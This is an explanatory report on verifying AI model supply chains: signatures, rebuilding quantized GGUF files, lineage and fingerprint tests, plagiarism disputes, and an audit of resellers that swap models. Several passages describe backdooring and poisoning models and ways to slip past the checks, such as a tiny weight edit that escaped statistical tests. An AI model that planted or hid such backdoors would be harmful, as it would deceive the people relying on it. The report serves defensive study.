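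Names can also change hands. Hive Security lists "namespace hijacking" among the ways to attack users of model hubs. If a developer deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, programs that still download from that address will get the new owner's files. A check against the developer's old public key would catch this, since the new owner doesn't have the secret key, but a check that relies on an identity may not. For example, if the bank accepts signatures from a certain email address and the contractor lets its domain lapse, whoever buys the domain can receive mail at that address and may be able to obtain a valid certificate. Researchers have already shown that attackers can replace the contents of public datasets by buying expired domains.

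Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers often sign or hash a model's weights but leave templates, scripts and configuration files unsigned, treating them as ordinary text that anyone may edit. They altered the answers of applications built on fifteen models without changing any weights. To do this, they split hidden logic between a configuration file and a wrapper, the script that prepares the model's input and processes its output. Each part looked harmless on its own.

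The demonstration also needed a secret value in the application's settings, so a real attacker would have to put it there. Signing every file would prevent an outsider from making such changes to an honest developer's package. Signing wouldn't help if the developer was the attacker, or if the bank took its wrapper from an unsigned online example.

An attacker can misuse genuine signatures too. Suppose the first version of the contractor's model leaked customers' details and the second version fixed the fault. Someone who controls the download site can supply the first version with its original signature, which is still valid. Kliukovkin notes that the attacker could also substitute a different model from the same signer. The bank can prevent both attacks by specifying the model and version it expects, or the exact hash. But the bank then has to update that record for every new release and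 notice if an attacker is holding new releases back.

The most basic weakness is that often nobody checks the files. Kliukovkin describes the usual practice in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of computers. Each time KServe starts a copy of a model, it downloads the weights from storage and runs them without verifying them. Companies that want signature checks at this point must set them up manually. One existing tool checks the files before the model starts, but it relies on something else to download them and covers only applications that an administrator has marked.

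Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download step, and the project was still reviewing the idea in July 2026. The system would refuse to start a model if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who can replace the model can also delete its signature. However, it would let the same attacker keep the bank's service from starting, which Kliukovkin considers the lesser harm. An optional mode would only warn the operator, and Kliukovkin says nobody should treat it as protection. Even the strict mode would check the files only once, so another program with access to the same storage could change them afterwards.

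### Signatures and marks on chips

A signature depends on the exact contents of the model files, so nobody can transfer it to a different model. Making a new one requires the signer's key or account. The markings on a chip have no such connection with the circuit underneath, so counterfeiters can sand them off and print new ones.

A signature also makes it less important where the buyer got the model, because a model that passes all the checks is the same whether it came from the developer, a hub or a stranger's server. Chip buyers, by contrast, avoid brokers because each resale gives someone another chance to swap the parts.

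Model signing has a weakness similar to the problem of overproduced chips, which have genuine circuits and markings and so can be detected only through the factory's production records. Someone who steals a signing key, or takes over the account behind it, can produce signatures that pass every test. If the thief used Sigstore, the model developer can look for these signatures in the transparency log, but a thief with a long-lived key can sign without leaving any public record.

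## Checking quantized copies by rebuilding them

A developer's signature covers only the files the developer released, but people who run language models on their own machines usually run a compressed copy that somebody else made. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that repackage models accounted for over 22% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with lmstudio-community alone accounting for 16.4%. Qwen explains in its documentation that it doesn't publish quantizations that work badly, and suggests users look for community copies instead. IBM is an exception, because it makes GGUF versions of its Granite models itself and publishes the scripts that build them.

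The volunteer in our example could sign the 4-bit copy, but the signature wouldn't show that the copy is faithful to its source. As Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a cheating quantizer can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored copy.

Comparing the file with another volunteer's copy doesn't help either. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found 738 cases where different publishers offered the same model with the same type of quantization. In 724 (98.1%), the publishers had no identical files. Wang and Buyya compared 23 pairs of copies made with different calibration settings, and in a typical pair, about a fifth of the comparable bytes differed.

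The bank could instead repeat the volunteer's quantization from the same inputs and compare the result with the published file. This is called re-derivation. A match shows that the published weights are exactly what those inputs produce. To get a match, though, the bank has to know every input that affects the result.

### How block quantization works

The open-source program llama.cpp includes a tool for making GGUF copies. One of its common 4-bit formats, Q4_K, divides the weights into superblocks of 256. According to Modular's reference page *block_Q4_K*, each superblock contains 128 bytes of 4-bit codes, 12 bytes of scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole superblock. The 12 bytes have room for sixteen 6-bit numbers, so each of eight groups of 32 weights gets its own scale and minimum. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

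The program recovers an approximate weight by multiplying the weight's code, a whole number from 0 to 15, by the group's scale and adding the group's minimum. Suppose a group has a minimum of −0.150 and includes the three weights in the table below, which shows the results for two possible scales.

| Original weight | Code at scale 0.0197 | Recovered weight | Code at scale 0.0202 | Recovered weight |
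|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.150 | 0 | −0.1500 | 0 | −0.1500 |
| 0.040 | 10 | 0.0470 | 9 | 0.0318 |
| 0.150 | 15 | 0.1455 | 15 | 0.1530 |

The tool tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. Here it keeps 0.0197, which has an error of 0.000069, compared with 0.000076 for 0.0202. An importance matrix can change the choice. If it doubles the importance of the error in the third weight, 0.0202 becomes the better scale (0.000085 compared with 0.000090), and the code for the middle weight changes from 10 to 9.

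A model has millions of such groups, and in some of them the two best scales are almost exactly tied. A difference in the last digit of the calculation can then change which scale the tool keeps.

### What the bank needs to repeat it

| Input | What it includes | Where the bank might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | The 16-bit weights before rounding | The contractor's repository, or a 16-bit GGUF file from the volunteer |
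| Recipe | The format used for each table of weights | The copy's header lists the formats; the model card usually gives only a name |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix, if the volunteer used one | The volunteer's repository |
| Other contents | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | The GGUF file itself |
| Build environment | The llama.cpp release, the type of processor, and the compiler (the program that turned llama.cpp's source code into machine instructions) with its settings | Some model cards give the release; the rest is usually missing |

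A format's name doesn't fully determine the recipe. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists options for storing particular tables in different formats, applying the importance matrix to only some of them, overriding metadata and removing whole layers. The standard recipe Q4_K_M already mixes formats, so an eight-billion-weight Llama model takes 4.89 bits per weight instead of 4.5.

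### None of 198 popular repositories recorded enough

Liu and Tsai checked how often publishers disclose these inputs. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they downloaded only the header of one representative file. They checked whether the source weights and any importance matrix were available, and whether the publisher had recorded the llama.cpp release and the build environment.

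No repository met all the requirements, but 148 (75%) lacked only the record of the release and build environment. That figure is an upper limit, because for a fine-tuned model Liu and Tsai also accepted the weights of its declared parent, which would not be the right source. Under a stricter requirement that the repository itself include a full-precision GGUF file, 111 (56%) had both the source weights and the calibration data available.

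The result of 0 out of 198 means that publishers had not disclosed enough, not that nobody could rebuild the files. The GGUF format has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that part of the check from its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, where 19 listed the llama.cpp release but none listed the compiler or processor type.

A bank can also guess the missing settings. If the rebuild matches the file, the guessing doesn't matter, because a tampered file would not match an honest rebuild by accident. But if it doesn't match, it's hard to tell whether the volunteer tampered with the file or the bank guessed wrong.

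### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai tested how well guessing works by trying to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski. Each repository had a full-precision GGUF file, an importance matrix and a model card that gave the llama.cpp release. The two compared the rebuilt files with the originals one table of weights at a time. They left out the metadata because llama.cpp automatically records in it where the importance matrix was stored on the publisher's disk.

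One of the eight files matched when rebuilt using only the information on the model card. Adding two further settings produced matches for most of the others.

The first setting was the recipe. For the three Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had stored some tables at higher precision than the standard recipe does, so Liu and Tsai instead used the formats they read from the published file's header.

The second was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that affects how a processor calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. The processor can round after the multiplication and after the addition, or combine the two steps and round once. The results sometimes differ in the last digit, which is enough to change the scale in a close case. By default, recent llama.cpp releases combine the steps on the arm64 processors in Apple's computers but not on the x86 processors in most servers.

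The table shows how many tables of weights matched. The arm64 results are with contraction turned off.

| File | x86, model card only | x86, actual recipe | arm64, actual recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
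| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched on x86, and five matched on arm64. Two more files on arm64 differed in only one table, and the difference was harmless because the table represented the same numbers with different codes for blocks of zeros.

No rebuild matched the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on, and Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. The mismatch is not evidence of tampering, but this method can't rule tampering out for this copy either.

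Liu and Tsai say that this publisher discloses more than most, so these repositories were favourable cases and seven out of eight is not an estimate for the whole hub. But the method also worked on both files they tried from a Granite model, which belongs to a different family and which the same publisher had quantized with a newer release.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce than the copies. Liu and Tsai recalculated it for the smallest model from the text the publisher linked to. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. The bank therefore needs the volunteer's actual matrix, not just the text used to calculate it.

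### A compiler setting that makes the results agree

Turning contraction off would remove much of the guesswork for new files. Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four formats on both types of processor. Only one format gave identical files with the default settings, but all four did with contraction off.

The loss in quality was negligible. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The measurement covered only one model and one format.

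The tool ggufpacker packages everything needed to rebuild a GGUF copy. Its developer had already identified the problem and proposed making this setting the default in llama.cpp. The proposal was still open in September 2026. Even if llama.cpp adopts it, publishers will need to record which release they used, because different releases can still produce different files with the setting on.

Liu and Tsai recommend that the volunteer sign a list of all inputs, including hashes of the source weights and the importance matrix. Proposed standards for recording a model's history don't require the matrix. Other people could then rebuild the copy and enter their results in a transparency log, and a single honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false copy. The bank wouldn't have to rebuild the copy itself.

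### Why a close match is not enough

If the bank can't reproduce the file exactly, it might accept a rebuild that comes close. Honest differences look different from crude tampering. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt a 4-bit copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model on a different type of processor, 0.22% of the weights changed. The typical change was 0.014 standard deviations, measured against the spread of weights in each table. Changing a 4-bit code by a single step usually moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far.

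They therefore counted the weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Between honest copies, the share of such weights ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on the two build environments. A bank that doesn't know the volunteer's environment has to tolerate differences of up to 0.19%. With that limit, the count caught every tested model in which an attacker had changed at least 0.2% of the weights at random. But an attacker could change nearly that many, about two million weights in this model, without raising an alarm.

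An attacker who chooses the weights carefully can do much more with far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai edited only the row of numbers that represents one word, keeping every change below the limit. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. None of their statistical tests detected the edits, though an exact comparison would have.

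### The cost of a spot check

The bank could reduce the computation by rebuilding only a random sample of superblocks. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, then by the formula for sampling chips, the bank would have to rebuild about 810,000, or 3% of the model, for a 95% chance of including at least one altered superblock. If the attacker has altered only one, the bank would have to rebuild 95% of them for the same chance. Even for the 3% sample, the bank would still have to download all 14 gigabytes of the source weights, because an ordinary hash covers the whole file. It would also need up to 0.65 gigabytes of hashes to confirm that the sampled blocks belong to the published file.

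A full rebuild is therefore usually the better choice. It doesn't need a graphics card, but llama.cpp loads the whole model into memory. That is easy for a model with eight billion weights, but the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion, takes up about 1,600 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and about 800 at 16.

### What an exact match can miss

An exact match shows that the volunteer quantized the source honestly, but the check passes even if the contractor's weights contain a backdoor. An attacker can also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated for GGUF in *Mind the Gap*.

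The check also depends on where the bank gets the inputs. If the bank uses the volunteer's own 16-bit GGUF file, it can miss changes made before quantization. Starting from the contractor's release avoids this but adds a conversion step that the bank must also reproduce. Liu and Tsai reproduced this step for the one model they tried.

The bank also has to judge the volunteer's choices, because the recipe in the published file shows which formats the volunteer used but not whether they were sensible. Even a genuine importance matrix can be a bad or malicious choice. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, so their test would not detect a poisoned chat template. The bank has to compare the template with the contractor's separately.

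### Reproducible software builds

Ordinary software has the same problem. A programmer may publish source code, but most users install a ready-made program and can't tell whether it came from that code. Since the early 2010s, volunteers have worked on reproducible builds, which let anyone repeat the build and get an identical file.

Rebuilding can verify most of Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for x86 computers in forky, the version under development, and 95.6% in trixie, the current release. Debian records the build environment when it makes each package, and the rebuilders use that record.

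Debian packages also go through a harder test that deliberately varies the build environment. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, lists 96.3% of forky's source packages for x86 as reproducible under those conditions. Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, considers the rebuilds of published packages more important to users because they check the files people install.

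Neither percentage is directly comparable with the 0 out of 198 for GGUF repositories, because Debian's figures measure successful rebuilds, whereas Liu and Tsai counted repositories with complete records. Mismatches also have different causes. In ordinary software, the most common are timestamps and folder names from the builder's computer, which programmers can remove or standardise without affecting what the program does. In quantized models, the weights themselves differ, so the person making the copy has to control the arithmetic.

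Debian's policy has said since 2017 that packages should be reproducible, but the release team began enforcing this only in May 2026, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*. Debian's next release will now exclude new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, although Debian allows exceptions.

A reproducible file may become impossible to rebuild later. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously reproduced exactly. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% of all the versions could still be reproduced. Most of the failed builds needed other software that was no longer available. A bank should therefore rebuild a quantized copy when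 it first adopts the model, and keep the inputs and the version of llama.cpp that worked.

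## Establishing what a fine-tuned model was made from

The bank can repeat the volunteer's rounding, which is a fixed calculation, but it usually can't repeat the contractor's fine-tuning. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so two training runs with the same settings can produce slightly different weights. The contractor is also unlikely to hand over its customers' letters. To find out what the fine-tune was made from, the bank has to rely on a record made during training or infer the parent from the finished model.

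The parent's identity affects more than the licence. If somebody finds a flaw in a base model, that model's users need to know which other models inherited the flaw. A developer's evaluation report on one base model is also of little use for a model that descends from another.

Many fine-tunes begin as an adapter, a small file of changes to add to the base model's weights. If the contractor publishes the adapter, the bank can avoid most of the problem by downloading the base model from the developer, checking its signature and adding the adapter itself. The bank then knows for certain which base model was used, but it still doesn't know how the adapter changes that model's behavior.

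### Signed records of training

If the contractor publishes only the finished model, it can attach a signed lineage statement that gives the code and settings used, along with hashes of the base model, the training data and the resulting weights. Linking models in this way is the second level of the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme for model signing.

The bank can compare the base model's hash in the statement with the developer's signed release, and the final model's hash with the file it downloaded. Both can match even if the statement is false, because nothing in it proves that the final model was made from the base model. A contractor who started from a different model could still list the developer's hash. The statement is therefore only as reliable as the person or system that produced it.

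Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for ordinary software, grades build records partly by how much control the programmer has over them. At level 1 a record exists, but the programmer may have written it. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from any step the programmer controls. In fine-tuning, the training run is the build, and the base model and the data are its inputs. A contractor using a level 3 service couldn't forge the record. But even at level 3, SLSA doesn't require the record to list every input, so a training script could download a different base model during the run without the record showing it.

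*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that writes internet standards. It describes a longer chain of five signed records, covering the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployed service and each answer the service gives. Every record after the first contains the hash of an earlier one. The training data's record holds the top hash of a Merkle tree of all the documents, which lets the developer prove that a particular document was included, but not that a poisoned one was absent.

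The draft's record for a quantized copy identifies its source model, but its record for weights refers only to training data. The bank would need the contractor to add a field for the base model. The draft was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

Training inside a trusted execution environment would give stronger evidence of which inputs produced the model. A program in the protected hardware hashes the base model and the data, trains the model and hashes the new weights. The hardware then signs a statement that identifies the program and includes those hashes. The contractor can't swap the base model without changing the statement, provided the program does what its published code describes and nobody has broken into the hardware.

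Proof-of-training schemes instead let a checker verify the training afterwards. The trainer records the order of the training examples and saves the weights at regular intervals. The checker repeats some of the intervals from their saved weights and compares each result with the next saved set. If the training had 100 intervals and the trainer cheated in one, a checker who repeated five at random would have a 5% chance of catching it. The checker has to accept small differences because graphics processors don't repeat their arithmetic exactly, and researchers have used that tolerance to forge proofs. Cryptographic versions need neither the tolerance nor access to the data, but they take far more computing than the training itself.

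| Record | Whom the bank must trust | Extra cost | Use for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's own statement | The contractor | Hashing the files | Possible now, but voluntary |
| SLSA, levels 2 and 3 | The operator of the training service | Training on a service that makes such records | Established for ordinary software; no public count for models |
| Sharif's chain | Whoever holds the provider's main signing key | Hashing every document and signing at each stage | A proposal |
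| Protected hardware | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the training program | Suitable processors and some loss of speed | No known routine use by large open-weight developers |
| Proof of training | The checker, or the cryptography | 16 gigabytes per saved copy of an eight-billion-weight model, plus the repeated training | Research |

### Comparing weights

Without a reliable record, the bank can look for traces of the parent in the fine-tune's weights. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights at the same positions have almost nothing in common. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two models' weights position by position, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

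cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² · √Σ *bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 for weights that are identical or differ only in overall scale, and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool downloads only samples, taken from the same positions in every model. For a model with seven billion weights, that is about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. The check takes around two minutes without a graphics card. It compares the suspect model with 37 base models, combining four kinds of evidence, including cosine similarity.

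Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models. If those pairs were independent, a tool with a 2.8% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. Many of the pairs share a model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The score excludes two harder cases. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose maker had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and it gave no verdict on a copy in a compressed format it couldn't unpack.

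Weight comparison can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge, a model made by averaging the weights of several others. If the parents' samples are *xᵢ*, the merged model's sample is roughly Σ *αᵢxᵢ*, where the shares *αᵢ* add up to 1, and the tool searches for the shares that fit best. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not classify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were nearly identical. The user also has to supply the right candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's real parent, the tool gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected ancestry rather than the proportions of a merge.

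Pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, can make the model's origin hard to detect by comparing raw weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with pruned versions, some of which had been trained further. Cosine similarity fell almost to zero, and a related measure stayed below 0.58 in every case. Both measures also fell clearly for some heavily fine-tuned models. The paper's own method, which is based on the model's computation instead of its raw weights, stayed close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models.

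A contractor who wants to hide a model's parent can reorder the model's internal units, which defeats three of the four kinds of evidence in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool. The fourth uses singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering leaves these values unchanged, so a model that matches its suspected parent on singular values but not on cosine similarity is suspicious. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool works against someone who retrains the model to disguise it.

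Another approach compares the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because descendants tend to inherit it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this direction stays highly similar after fine-tuning, merging and quantization. The method is vulnerable to changes that break the model's safety training, so it would be least dependable for models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards.

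### Testing whether two models agree unusually often

If the bank can only send prompts to the contractor's model, it can test whether the model's answers are unusually similar to those of its supposed parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the first token of each reply.

The tester gives both models the same *T* random prompts, avoiding ones like "To be or not to" that almost any model would continue in the same way. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two models choose the same token. No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. So the tester repeats the comparison with several control models that are definitely not ancestors of the suspect, which gives a similarity μᵢ for each control. The parent must beat all of them by more than chance would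 explain. A standard test for the difference between two proportions uses

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *T*), where *p* = (μ + μᵢ) / 2

Suppose the contractor's model agrees with the developer's on 46% of prompts and with the closest control on 43%. With 1,000 prompts, *z* is 1.35, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. That exceeds the usual 5% limit, so the test doesn't confirm that the developer's model is the parent. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, *z* is 2.34 and the chance falls to about 1%, so the developer's model passes against this control. The tester applies stricter limits to the other controls to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

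Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on popular Hugging Face models without naming the parent in advance. Precision is the share of the test's matches that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall, 1–4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
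| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more of the real parents, but it also makes small similarities statistically significant, and some of these come from similar training data rather than descent. Choosing the prompts on which the known models disagree most was about as accurate with 500 prompts as choosing them at random was with 3,000.

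The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones. The controls should include models made for the same kind of work, because a medical model will naturally agree more with another medical model than with a general one.

The bank's task is easier because the contractor has named a parent model. When Nikolić and colleagues tested a single named parent, precision was close to 100%, while recall stayed about the same. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the two models are related, but failing it is weak evidence that the contractor lied, because the test missed between 11% and 18% of real parents even with 3,000 prompts. The results cover only models with up to four billion weights whose makers weren't trying to evade the test.

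A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), makes the same assumption about evasion. It needs only text from the suspect model, but the tester must have access to the parent model's next-token scores to build the prompts. Similar tests can help a customer check a remote service.

Tests of agreement might also detect distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on another model's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the new model inherits no weights. Nikolić and colleagues give no separate error rate for distilled models, so it is unclear how often their test would detect them.

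All these methods are better at identifying a model's family than its direct parent. Suppose the contractor started from someone else's fine-tune of the developer's model and didn't mention it. The result would still resemble the developer's model far more than any control, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the contractor had told the whole truth. To notice the extra step, the bank would have to think to include that particular fine-tune in the comparison.

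### Fingerprints planted by the developer

A developer can make its models easier to recognise by training a secret response into them before release. In the simplest version, the model gives a fixed reply to a prompt that nobody else would think of. If the contractor's model gives the same reply, it almost certainly descends from the developer's.

*KinGuard* (2026) trains a model for 300 passes on a special collection of texts, then identifies it by how well it continues them rather than by a fixed reply. To check a suspect model, the method gives it the first half of a text, measures how well it continues, and uses statistics to tell whether it does better on these texts than on others.

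Further training can erase a planted fingerprint, and merging dilutes it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) sets out a demanding test that involves fine-tuning the marked model on public instruction data, merging it with other models in nine proportions from 10% to 90%, and pruning most of its layers. Distillation would probably lose the fingerprint too, unless the new model's training included the secret prompts.

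The bank can't use this method without either the secret prompt or the developer's help. Once the prompt is public, a dishonest contractor can train the same reply into an unrelated model and pass it off as the developer's. The fixed-reply kind is also technically a backdoor, though a harmless one. A scanner that found it would raise an alarm, and the bank would have to ask the developer whether it was deliberate.

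### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known dispute over a hidden base model began on 4 July 2025, when a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group argued that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-weight model that Huawei had described as trained from scratch, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The suspected method was upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a larger "mixture of experts" by reusing its weights in several parallel parts.

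The two models have different shapes, so HonestAGI didn't compare them weight by weight. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Attention uses four tables of weights in each layer. For each table, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the weights are, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between different models' curves.

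Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four tables, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for Pangu's feed-forward tables, another part of each layer, also closely matched Qwen2.5-14B's. Yoon and colleagues also checked a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and its curves still resembled its parent's. Zhang (2025) reports that Huawei's published code also contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team.

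Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and said it had properly licensed and marked it. That would account for the copyright notice, because a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights.

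It doesn't explain why the curves are so similar, but the similarity doesn't prove that one model was made from the other either. Each curve reduces billions of weights to one number per layer, a few dozen in all. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared training methods, and the 0.927 between the Huawei and Alibaba models is not far above that. But Huawei and Alibaba were not supposed to share training methods. Twelve models are too few to show how often two independent developers would produce such similar curves.

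The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun it, and the question remained open.

### Two Korean disputes that ended differently

Six months later, a similar accusation collapsed within three days. On 1 January 2026 Ko, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of the teams South Korea's government was funding to build AI models from scratch. Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage presented its full training records on 2 January at a public session broadcast on YouTube. Ko apologised the next day.

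The mistake was to rely on the cosine similarity of LayerNorm weights, which is high for almost any two models because the weights are nearly all positive and often close together. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives the ordinary correlation, which is −1 for these lists.

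Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and found a correlation of about 0.01 between the LayerNorm weights of Solar and GLM, the same as for unrelated models. A known fine-tune of GLM had a correlation of about 1 with it. The paper noted that LayerNorm weights are too small a part of the model to show on their own whether Solar was derived from GLM.

Weight comparison correctly indicated that another team in the same programme, Naver Cloud, had reused part of an existing model. Outsiders noticed that the weights of its vision encoder, the part that processes images, were very similar to those in a Qwen model. Naver admitted using the Qwen encoder and called this an engineering choice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. On 15 January the ministry disqualified Naver because it had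 not trained its model from newly initialised weights, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports. Ten outside specialists had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs.

In both Korean cases, the accused company supplied information that outsiders couldn't get from the weights alone. Upstage provided its records, and Naver made an admission. Records produced only after an accusation would be more convincing if the company had entered their hashes in a transparency log during training, before it faced a particular accusation.

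### Lineage tests and re-marked chips

Finding Qwen's weights inside Naver's model is like dissolving the coating on a re-marked chip and finding another manufacturer's name underneath. Both can expose a false origin because the seller left some trace of the real one. However, a model's maker can keep training or pruning it until the traces fade, whereas a chip's die still identifies its manufacturer after years of use.

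Confirming a model's origin is also less reassuring than confirming a chip's. A new chip from the right maker, unaltered since, is what the buyer ordered. But the contractor was supposed to alter the developer's model, and a lineage test can't distinguish training on banking letters from training on a backdoor. A backdoored model with only a few changed weights can even get a higher similarity score than one an honest contractor trained thoroughly, because it remains closer to its parent.

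## Checking which model a remote service is running

A customer who receives only text from a hosting company has no model file to hash. When the bank sends the host a letter, the host returns a draft reply and the name of a model, but it can give any name.

The host can save a lot of money by loading a lower-precision copy or a smaller model. At 16 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model requires at least eleven graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An 8-bit copy fits on six, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 fits on two.

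In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a host may also swap models for operational reasons, such as rerouting requests when the promised model is overloaded. They also list ways to hide a swap. The host can use a compressed copy that behaves almost like the original, send only some requests to the substitute, use the promised model for suspected test questions, or withhold technical details that would help an auditor.

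### An audit of services that resell frontier models

The most detailed evidence of substitution comes from "shadow" services, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. Their customers often can't afford the official service or live where it isn't available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) identified 17 such services by searching the code behind research papers. Researchers had used them in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear information about their identity ran 15 of the services.

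The audit covered 24 combinations of three popular services, labelled A, E and H, and eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, the researchers asked each reseller and the official service the same questions in mathematics, science, medicine and law. They also used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of prompts, turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the known model with the closest list.

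Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched the wrong model.

| Promised model | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
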